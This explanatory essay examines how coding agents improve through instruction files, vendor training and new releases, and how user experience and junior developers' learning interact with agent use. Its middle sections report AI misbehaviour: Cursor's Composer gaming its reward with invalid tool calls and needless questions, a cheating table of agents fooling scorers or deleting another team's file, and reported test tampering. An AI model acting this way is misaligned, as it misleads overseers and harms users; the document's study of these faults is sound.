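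Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, detected no such effect. He told Claude Code to start every function with a particular comment, which it never did without the instruction, and varied the file from 25 to 500 lines over 1,650 sessions. Both could be right if adherence depends on how many rules a piece of code has to satisfy at once. Most of a long file may be irrelevant to the function the agent is writing, and adding a comment is a very easy rule to follow.

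McMillan did find that the agent followed the instruction less often as it wrote more functions in a session, although the decline was uneven and he had not set out to test this. Users notice something similar. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes writing a careful CLAUDE.md file for each module, then having to remind the agent about it in the chat.

In real projects, agents follow some instructions and not others. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check 2,053 instructions against code that agents had committed to public projects. The agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. These figures are rough, because half the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and about three in ten of the scripts the researchers examined by hand checked the instruction incorrectly. The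 study also can't show how often the agents would have done the same without being told.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *TellOnce*. They took real cases in which users had corrected coding agents and built 19 new tasks where the same preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files before finishing, applied. Across six models, the agents satisfied the following shares of the preferences.

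| What the agent had | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| No record of the corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory system that looked up past corrections | 42.5% |
| All the rules in context | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in context | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Putting the rules in the agent's context prevented about a third of the violations. Checks prevented more, because they examined what the agent had done. In the full TellOnce system, a program or a second model checks the agent's work for violations and can send it back for revision.

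This supports Glyph's advice to add an automatic test whenever a model makes an error. It also fits what happened when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reran his old failures on a newer model. The only one that recurred was not updating a count in the documentation, and an automatic check blocked it every time.

If a note about the hundred-order limit works most of the time, it raises the acceptance rate, but the supervisor still has to look for the fault. An automatic test that runs every export on a customer with a thousand orders lets the supervisor stop looking for it. This helps only with faults that a test can detect, such as a missing order, and not with an overcomplicated design.

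### Training on users' reactions

Some vendors change the model's weights in response to what users do. The best-documented case is Composer, the coding model in the editor Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from people's work with the current version and turns users' responses into reward signals. The company then adjusts all the weights to make well-received behaviour more likely, tests the new version for loss of ability and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

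When the company compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, training of this kind made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and dissatisfied replies 3.13% less likely. These improvements are small but can accumulate over many cycles.

The training signal is very different from an explanation to a junior. A junior would learn little if a supervisor silently replaced their code with something better. When a supervisor does this to an agent's code, the vendor can still record that the agent's edit did not last. However, if the agent writes an export that stops at the hundredth order and nobody notices, the edit stays and the fault looks like a success.

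Training on reactions can also reward the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts weren't penalised. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking before a risky choice is a good sign in a junior developer, but here it came from a flaw in the reward. Cursor had to correct both problems.

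Vendors have used similar data for the suggestions that appear as a programmer types. GitHub first tried to train a model to predict a developer's next edit from finished code changes. The model too often suggested nothing, and the company concluded that it needed records of people's changes as they edited.

An older method reacts to the individual user immediately. According to Cursor, a researcher found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to predict whether the user would accept a suggestion, based partly on whether they had accepted the previous one. A rejection could therefore affect the next suggestion, but only by changing the predicted chance that the user would accept it.

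A single supervisor has almost no influence on training like Composer's. A correction of a few hundred tokens is a tiny part of an update based on billions, and everyone who uses the model gets the update. Even if a company keeps its data out of training, its developers still get the new version. The supervisor benefits from other people's corrections, but would benefit just as much without making any.

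This could change if vendors trained separate versions for separate customers. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. Corrections from five colleagues could then accumulate in one model, much as they do in a junior developer, and the company that paid for them would get most of the benefit.

### New releases

A new model can improve a tool far more than notes do. In VibeMemBench, GLM-5 solved 55.0% of the tasks without any memory, and its successor GLM-5.2 solved 76.8%, a gain of almost 22 points. Giving GLM-5 a lesson that had helped another model raised its score by only 2.4 points, even though the researchers had chosen the tasks because such a lesson existed. Khatri's near misses suggest that agents fail mainly because they lack skill, and if so, a more skilled model helps more than another page of project facts.

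A release can also make it worthwhile to delegate tasks that used to be faster to do by hand. In the earlier example, the slow-to-check tool took an average of 70 minutes of the supervisor's time for a task that would take an hour by hand. If a new model raises the tool's acceptance rate from 0.5 to 0.8, the average falls to about 44 minutes, even though each attempt still takes half an hour to check. The time lost on earlier tasks did not produce this improvement. Someone who had written the code by hand until the release would now have the same tool without having lost that time.

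Developers who lose time with a tool therefore have a reason to try it again after each release, since the model may have improved, but not to keep using it in the meantime. Releases can also make old corrections unnecessary, as happened in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project, and may introduce new faults that users haven't learned to expect.

### How this compares with a junior's learning

The three kinds of improvement differ from a junior developer's learning in what causes them, how soon they arrive, how far they extend and who benefits.

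| | Junior developer | Written correction | Vendor training on reactions | New release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this correction cause the improvement? | Yes, if the junior understands it | Yes, if someone records it and the agent follows it | Barely, as one reaction among a great many | No |
| How soon does it help? | The same day for a fact, over months for judgement | In the next session | Within hours at the fastest, but in small steps | When the vendor releases a better model |
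| Does it carry over to new cases? | Often, if the junior grasps the reason | To close variants, and further if the wording is right | Yes, where many users' needs are alike | Yes, but without the project's unwritten rules |
| Who benefits? | The team, and later other employers | Everyone whose agent reads the file | All users of the model | All users of the model |

Only the written correction resembles investing in a junior developer, because the supervisor spends time now and the same team saves time later. It is also best suited to knowledge that is, in Gary Becker's terms, firm-specific. A vendor has good reason to teach its model to handle long lists in general, since every customer benefits, but it will probably never learn about one company's order system.

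Critics reply that notes are a poor substitute for understanding. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes agents' memories and skills as often little more than indexed text files, with no mechanism for sustained learning. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, Edward Yang says that to equip an agent for a senior engineer's job, someone might write down everything that matters about a project, but would have to do it again for the next one. A new senior engineer picks up this knowledge on the job, and Yang thinks a model could do the same if researchers solved continual learning, the problem of getting a model to keep learning as it works.

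The evidence supports much of this criticism. The agents' own notes did not clearly help on new problems, and whole instruction files have not measurably raised success rates. But a note can be worth writing even if it doesn't amount to understanding. In the export example, the senior spent 35 minutes explaining the fault and checking the second version. If a five-minute note prevents the same fault half the time, it saves an average of 17.5 minutes whenever the fault would otherwise have occurred. Preventing the fault even once saves more time than the note took to write.

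The note also saves colleagues time. If five people share the instruction file and the fault would have come up twenty times in a year, the note saves them about 350 minutes in total. The earlier example of five people each discovering the same fault separately applies only if none of them writes it down where the others' agents will read it. Explaining the limit to a junior helps only that person's work, and only until they leave, while the note stays in the project for a new colleague's agent to read on the first day.

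A note that stays can also go out of date. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures in a repository of his own documents and scripts, and the largest group, 48, involved documentation that was no longer true. He also cites a study of 1,867 projects in which instruction files more than tripled in length over their lifetimes, and people were less likely to delete older instructions than newer ones. If the company replaces its order system, a junior who worked on the change will know that the hundred-order limit no longer applies, but the agent will keep reading about the limit until someone deletes the line.

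## Whether experience with a tool reduces the checking it needs

A user's knowledge of a tool can go out of date just as an instruction file can, and this affects one of the savings claimed for users who learn. In the earlier example, an experienced user checked each result in fifteen minutes instead of twenty, which saves time overall only if the shorter check still finds the faults that matter. Suppose 20 of every 100 results are faulty, and the twenty-minute check would find all of them while the fifteen-minute check finds 18. Over 100 results, the user saves 500 minutes and misses two faults. If each missed fault takes more than 250 minutes to track down and repair later, the full check would have taken less time overall.

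Experience with a tool makes a shorter check safe only if the tool's errors occur where a user can learn to expect them. What the user has learned must also hold for the next version, and the user must keep paying attention even though the tool is usually right.

### Can users predict where a model will go wrong?

A reviewer who knows a junior developer can often guess where the junior will make mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025) explain in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People also make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and they often say "I don't know" about the subjects they get wrong. For example, a junior whose export stops at the hundredth order has probably written other code that stops at the hundredth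 record, and may well have mentioned being unsure how the order system works.

Schneier and Sanders argue that language models give none of these clues. A model's errors are spread more evenly across topics, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. In their example, a model that correctly explains what makes a product profitable might still get wrong what money is, so someone using it for a business problem can't rely on the correct explanation alone.

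Their essay is an argument from experience, and later evidence supports only part of it. On confidence, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which gives users some sign of uncertainty where they would want one. But Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments, and Cursor's Composer at one stage learned to ask questions merely to avoid a penalty for bad code.

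Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether errors really are scattered. One of their datasets, MathCAMPS, has 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted into 49 topics. For each topic, they calculated two numbers:

- coverage = the model's wrong answers in the topic / all its wrong answers
- error ratio = the model's wrong answers in the topic / its right answers in the topic

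A topic has high coverage if it accounts for many of the model's errors, and a high error ratio if the model is often wrong on it. The researchers considered a topic worth warning users about if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three was wrong.

GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a more capable model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. If the topics are about the same size, a user who rechecked only the weak ones would read a tenth of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to find more than a third of its errors, and 2% of GPT-4o's answers to find 11% of its errors. The errors therefore cluster more than Schneier and Sanders suggest, and knowing the weak topics helps a user decide where to look first. But checking only those topics would miss 62% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors and 89% of GPT-4o's.

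These are old models, and the problems are school mathematics rather than code, but one part of the result should still apply to newer tools. As a model improves, fewer kinds of task have a high error rate, so users have fewer weak spots to learn, and these may account for less of what goes wrong. Stringham and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for very accurate models. That would identify more topics, but most of the answers in them would be correct.

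Users also have to discover the pattern, which is hard. The researchers tested several automated methods for describing what a model's errors have in common. The methods had mixed success at finding topics where the researchers already knew the model was weak. A single developer sees far fewer errors, and those errors aren't labeled.

Telling people about the patterns helped them predict when the model would fail, but their accuracy when working with it did not show the same benefit. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can correctly doubt a model's answer and still be unable to solve the problem. A developer who knows that agents often mishandle time zones also has to know how time zones work. This fits the finding in Anthropic's expertise study that knowledge of the subject affects success.

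### Judging a model as if it were a person

When people don't know a model's weak spots, they guess from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* In one of their examples, one model can answer only arithmetic questions. A second can also answer questions about multivariable calculus, but not about single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus may reasonably assume that it can handle single-variable calculus too, and give it all three kinds of question.

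If there are equal numbers of each kind of question, the second model gets a third of its questions wrong, while the first gets none wrong because its user gives it only arithmetic. But the second model also gives twice as many right answers, so which is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

A study of how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. When they did revise it, their changes were consistent enough for a program to predict.

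Vafa and colleagues used those predictions to estimate how well models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident after a short exchange. The respondents saw only one answer at a time, so the study provides little evidence about developers who have used the same agent for months. It does suggest that a developer's first guesses about what an agent can do will be poor, and that an impressive result is an especially bad reason to check the next one less.

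A silly mistake can also make people trust a tool too little. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people judged a system less accurate if it failed on an easy task than on a hard one. Judging a developer this way makes sense, because one who can't write a loop probably can't design a database. But a coding agent that fails at the easy job might still do the harder one well, and a user who gives up on it loses the time it would have saved.

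### How many good results justify checking less

Knowing where a tool often fails tells a user where to check harder, but to save time the user also has to know where checking is unnecessary, which takes much more evidence. If a tool fails on a share *f* of some kind of task, the chance of *n* good results in a row is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tool that fails on 14% of those tasks still has a 5% chance of producing twenty good results in a row. Equally strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1% requires about 300 good results in a row, each confirmed by a full check.

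Few supervisors check 300 pieces of a junior's work before they start to check less closely. They need less evidence because they can ask the junior how the code works. If a junior can explain that the order system returns long lists in parts, and how to tell when the last part has arrived, the senior has a reason to expect correct exports, invoices and reports. A coding agent can explain this equally well, but its explanation is weaker evidence about its next piece of work, since the agent in Guo and colleagues' tests could fix a flaw and then repeat it on a different problem in the same session.

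The number of good results needed also depends on how much damage a fault would do. For a script that someone will run once and delete, a failure rate of 14% may be acceptable, so twenty may be enough.

### What a new version does to the user's knowledge

A user who gives the tool ten tasks of the same kind a week needs thirty weeks to collect 300 good results. By then, the vendor may well have replaced the model, and what the user learned about the old model can be harmful even if the new one is better.

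In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied people who decide whether to follow an AI system's recommendations. With practice, people learn roughly where the system is right and where it is wrong. An update may raise the system's overall accuracy while introducing errors in cases where the old version was reliable. People keep trusting it in those cases and accept the new errors. In the experiments, such updates could make the person and the system perform worse together, although the system alone performed better.

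An updated coding tool could make fewer errors overall while more of them get past its user. In an invented example, the old version fails on 20 of every 100 tasks, all involving long lists. The user has learned this, checks those tasks carefully and finds every fault. The new version fails on only 10 of every 100 tasks. Five involve long lists, and five involve dates, which the old version always handled correctly. The user finds the first five faults but misses the other five, whereas none got past the user before.

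Bansal and colleagues measured how well an update preserves what users know by its compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the old version got 80 tasks right and the new one gets 75 of those right, so compatibility is about 94%. An update can therefore score fairly high and still fail on tasks that a user has stopped checking.

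The researchers also tested ordinary retraining on three high-stakes prediction tasks and found it didn't reliably produce compatible updates. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors more than old ones, so developers can trade some accuracy for compatibility. A junior's improvement is usually compatible without special effort, since someone who learns to handle long lists doesn't normally forget how to handle dates.

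Later work supports the general point, though it doesn't follow users of a coding agent through an update. Vafa and colleagues proved that if one model is at least as good as another on every question, and neither gets everything right or everything wrong, the weaker model can always be made to perform better by choosing which questions each one gets. The proof doesn't show how often people choose questions that way. Stringham and colleagues found that the number of weak topics on the same mathematics problems ranged from one for GPT-4o to seven for Claude 3 Sonnet, so a list of one model's weak spots could be a poor guide to another's.

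Current agents also differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating here as fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a file that another team was still using. The two sources give these rates for nine of the 20 models.

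| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. For example, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be due to chance. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. The scenarios also don't measure how often these agents would cheat in a particular team's work, and cheating is only one kind of fault.

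Even so, the table shows that experience with one model can be poor preparation for another. A developer who has used GPT-6.2 Astra for months may have learned that checking for this kind of cheating is a waste of time, but if they then give a task to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chance of cheating could be nearly eighty times as high. Switching in the other direction is safer, because the developer only wastes some time checking for a rare fault.

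The vendor's name isn't a reliable guide either, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Developers can also face this problem without a new release. Most of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* matched the model to the difficulty of the task, so in one afternoon they might use models that differ in how much checking they need.

Some knowledge lasts longer, since a user who has learned to check whether an agent did more than the task required can check the same thing with any model. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts and sorts them into broad categories. "Overeagerness" appears in 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions in 17.2%, and tampering with tests in only 1.2%. The collection can't show which faults are most common, though, because people report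 only what they notice, and a language model assigned the categories.

Users' knowledge of their own code lasts even longer. A new model doesn't change that the order system returns a hundred records at a time, or that a fault in the payment code does more harm than one in an internal report. Users who read the payment code carefully for that reason can keep doing so after every release. If they skip it because the last model never got it wrong, they have to collect new evidence when the model changes.

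### How familiarity affects attention

Even a user who knows exactly where a tool fails may stop looking for those failures. This is automation complacency, the tendency to check an automated system less carefully because it is usually right. *Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), helps distinguish complacency from cases where it is reasonable to check less. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little do work by hand that it could have done. Lee and See also discuss resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in the system's ability. A developer whose trust has good resolution might accept a test script after a glance but still read a database change line by line.

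The same drop in checking could therefore be well judged or complacent, depending on what the tool can do. But careful checking gets less rewarding as a tool improves. If each check takes 20 minutes and half of the results are faulty, a user finds a fault every 40 minutes on average. That rises to 200 minutes when one result in ten is faulty, and to 2,000 minutes, or more than four working days, when one in a hundred is. Those days may still be worthwhile if the fault would delete customers' data, but the user sees little sign of that in daily work.

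In a study published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic measured how much attention people pay when Claude Code asks for permission to act. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

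Complacency would produce this drop, but the drop accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had caught 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 of the 1,053 commands, only 36 more than they did. Most testers who saw the command early in a session also approved it, because they either hadn't read it or didn't see the danger. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If testers who approved requests quickly were also more likely to reach their fiftieth request, some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than how long they had been working.

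The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Deciding whether to allow one command in the middle of a job is different from reviewing finished code, so the study is strong evidence that people approve permission requests without much thought, but weaker evidence about how they read code.

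Even a developer with a lot to lose can become careless. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a senior engineer who guessed that Claude Code let him do a week's work in two days. Months later, features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He knew he should review the code carefully, but he found it hard to understand code he hadn't written and "easy to just blow it off" under pressure to work faster. He went back to writing most of his code by hand. This is one person's story, chosen for an article about the problems of AI coding, but the engineer had the experience and the incentive that Anthropic's testers lacked.

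### What users approve and what they reject

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure alone can't show that, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every one will also approve 97% of them. Better evidence is that about 62% of users have at some point told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands or used a mode that skips the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

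The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work, so they haven't simply stopped paying attention. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the agent will build, and the user usually has an opinion about that. Rejecting a plan can also save hours of work in the wrong direction. Users may reject a sound plan just because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that people keep checking when their judgement has a reasonable chance of changing the result, and stop when they are repeatedly asked to confirm the same harmless thing.

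Complacency also distorts what users learn. Suppose a tool fails on 10% of tasks and a hurried user notices one fault in five. The user sees the tool fail only 2% of the time and concludes that it needs even less checking. Some of the missed faults will show up later, but the user may not connect them with the session that caused them, as with the duplicated tests that Böckeler describes.

Reviewers can also become complacent about people, which may be one reason established developers at Google received fewer comments than newcomers. But a junior developer whose work is checked less closely after a year has had that year to improve, unlike a tool that still runs the same model.

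### What experienced users do differently

In Claude Code's usage records, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

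Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before the agent takes it, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, they have stopped attending to routine commands and now focus on where they can change the result. If so, they may be supervising at least as well as before, with less effort.

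The same figures would appear if users were paying less attention. Automatic approval takes no effort, and many people may turn it on just because permission requests annoy them. Interruptions would then rise because users who object to an action can no longer reject a request and have to interrupt the agent instead. Experienced users who have turned the requests off could therefore interrupt more often than new users while catching fewer problems overall.

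The reasons for interrupting are consistent with both interpretations. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Others didn't involve a fault, such as the 7% that happened because the user had received enough help to continue alone. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, interruptions that supply information or corrections would rise with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. About 97% of turns would still have no such interruption, and the records don't show how many of those turns contained a fault.

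Anthropic itself offers two less flattering explanations: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input from a person, and some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people finding the setting, since Claude Code asks for approval by default. The comparison between new and experienced users also has the same weakness as the chatbot data, because people who were uncomfortable with the agent may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

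Better models could also change the figures. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These staff intervened less as they gained experience, whereas Claude Code users in general intervene more. Interventions can fall because the agent needs less help, or rise because users have become more alert or are trying harder tasks. The number of interventions doesn't show whether users catch the faults that occur.

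To find that out, researchers would need to know where the faults are. They could plant faults in some recorded runs of an agent, give the same set of runs to new and experienced users, and measure how many faults each group found and how long it took. Some faults should be typical of the agent and others unusual, and some should be much more harmful than others. The two readings lead to different predictions.

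| Measurement | If experienced users aim their attention better | If they pay less attention |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | As many as new users, in less time | Fewer, in less time |
| Faults missed | Mostly harmless ones | Harmful ones too, even where the agent often fails |
| Interruptions | More of them stop the agent from making a mistake | No more of them do |
| First weeks with a new model | Users check more until they know its habits | Users check as little as before |

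The experiment would have to use developers' own projects, or at least code they know well, to avoid the main weakness of the tester study. It would also have to last much longer than an afternoon. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so a user could see hundreds of harmless requests between serious faults.

Vendors hold some of the necessary data. Anthropic can link one person's Claude Code sessions over time, which would show whether the same people interrupt more as they gain experience or whether people who interrupt less tend to leave. It could also compare sessions that used the same model for similar tasks, and count rejected requests together with interruptions. But usage records contain only the faults that somebody noticed. To measure the faults that users missed, researchers would have to plant some deliberately or wait a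 long time for bugs to appear in working software.

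## Whether juniors still learn when the tool writes the code

The argument for supervising juniors assumes that they write the code themselves. Suppose the junior in the export example has an agent write the function and submits it without reading it. The senior finds that the export stops at the hundredth order and spends fifteen minutes explaining why. The junior pastes the explanation into the agent's chat, and the agent returns a correct version. The model's weights haven't changed, and the junior may know no more about the order system than before, so the senior's fifteen minutes may have produced only a corrected function.

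If juniors often work this way, the second premise of the argument for training them fails, because correcting the work no longer teaches the person who submitted it. But a junior could instead read the agent's code, ask the agent how the order system returns records, and learn faster than someone working alone.

### When to give juniors the tools

Beck's ramp-up of nine months instead of 24 depends mainly on juniors spending less time searching. A junior who would have needed three hours to work out which programming interface to use can spend twenty minutes comparing options the AI has found, then spend the time saved on learning. Beck warns that this "doesn't happen automatically" and that accepting whatever the AI produces doesn't count. He has watched juniors work this way, but the nine months are an illustration, and a company that sells AI code review sponsored his post.

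Kretz and Steinhagen think that juniors develop judgement during the slow part of the work. In their view, a junior who spends three days finding out why a simulation goes wrong learns something that no write-up can teach: "The struggle is the curriculum." They suggest turning AI off only for the first sprint, a work period of a few weeks, so that juniors form their own understanding of a problem before the tool influences it.

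The disagreement is partly about the value of Beck's three hours of searching. The junior spends some of that time reading the wrong documentation, but doing so may also teach them what else the system can do.

Luke Plant tells his trainees to turn AI assistants off, and he explains why in *Why I’m not letting the juniors use GenAI for coding*. His example is a script that a model wrote to merge two databases. Both databases numbered their records from one, so the script had to renumber the records and keep a list matching each old number to its new one. If a number was missing from the list, the script should have stopped with an error, but it was written to keep the old number, which might now belong to a different record. This could have corrupted the data without warning. The list happened to be complete, so the script worked, and a beginner who tested it would have found nothing wrong.

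If a junior had written that line, Plant would ask what they were thinking. They might say that doing something is better than crashing, and he could correct that belief, making the same mistake less likely elsewhere. If the junior had only prompted a model, there would be no such belief to correct. The junior could resolve to check more carefully next time, but Plant doubts that people can spot such faults before they have practised writing correct code.

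In March 2026, Plant added that he had since used agents to produce substantial, high-quality projects while writing related code himself. He still planned to write a Rust project by hand, although an agent would be much faster, because he wanted to get good at the language. His rule therefore applies even when agents write good code.

### Learning an unfamiliar library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial by two Anthropic researchers, tested what people learn when AI helps them with something new. The 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution. Everyone then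 took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was about three quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group (Cohen's d = 0.74). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did worse than about 77% of the people without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could be due to chance.

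The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill that someone checking an agent's work needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They were all new to the library, though, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

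Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
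| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer, as Beck would predict. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose how to use the assistant, those who asked about concepts may have been better at learning libraries anyway.

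### What students understood of their own code

Shen and Tamkin expected an agent to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people think about the task while writing questions and an agent requires less of this. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*, but tested whether people understood their own code, a narrower question than whether they had learned a skill.

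In one study, 54 computer science students had fifty minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that explained syntax and gave short, generic examples, but couldn't see their code and had been told not to write the game for them. The students with the agent built more complete websites in less time. Everyone then answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

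| Question | Agent | Chatbot | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The students with the agent barely recognised their own code, since guessing would get half of the snippet questions right. The third row matters more to a supervisor, because a developer has to know what a line is for but doesn't need to remember its wording. The last row is the best result for the agent, because predicting the effect of a change is part of debugging. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, although both groups got about a quarter of them wrong.

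The students then had twenty minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and another way to win, this time with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others. Two effects seem to have cancelled out. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from the agent's better code added about 18 percentage points to its users' results, while their poorer understanding took away about 20. This kind of evidence can't prove that understanding caused the difference, but the result fits Plant's worry that a junior may submit good code and then struggle to change it.

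Some habits were associated with better understanding. Students who turned the requirements into technical instructions, for example by naming the page element that should show a message, averaged 74% on the questions, while those who copied the requirements into the chat averaged 65%. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for those who just sent the next prompt, which accepted the changes automatically. The students who approved each file already knew more about web development, but the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for that. Even these students understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

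The study also shows why a supervisor may not notice the problem. Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web development built better websites. With the agent, beginners' websites were as good as those of more skilled students, but the beginners understood them less. A supervisor who sees only the finished code therefore can't judge from its quality how much a junior using an agent knows.

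### How far these results reach

Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and both tested people within hours. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 programming students, the difference lasted at least two days. The AI group scored higher on the coding task (89% versus 69%), but 48 hours later, 41% of them couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others.

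AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it. Most of the gain remained after a week. It went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The same paper reports trials, with 1,222 participants in total, in which using AI made people do worse when they later worked without it. The harm was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

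The tool's design may matter too. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a randomised study of 54 people, participants learned most from an assistant that withheld complete solutions and came with a workbench for running and debugging their own code.

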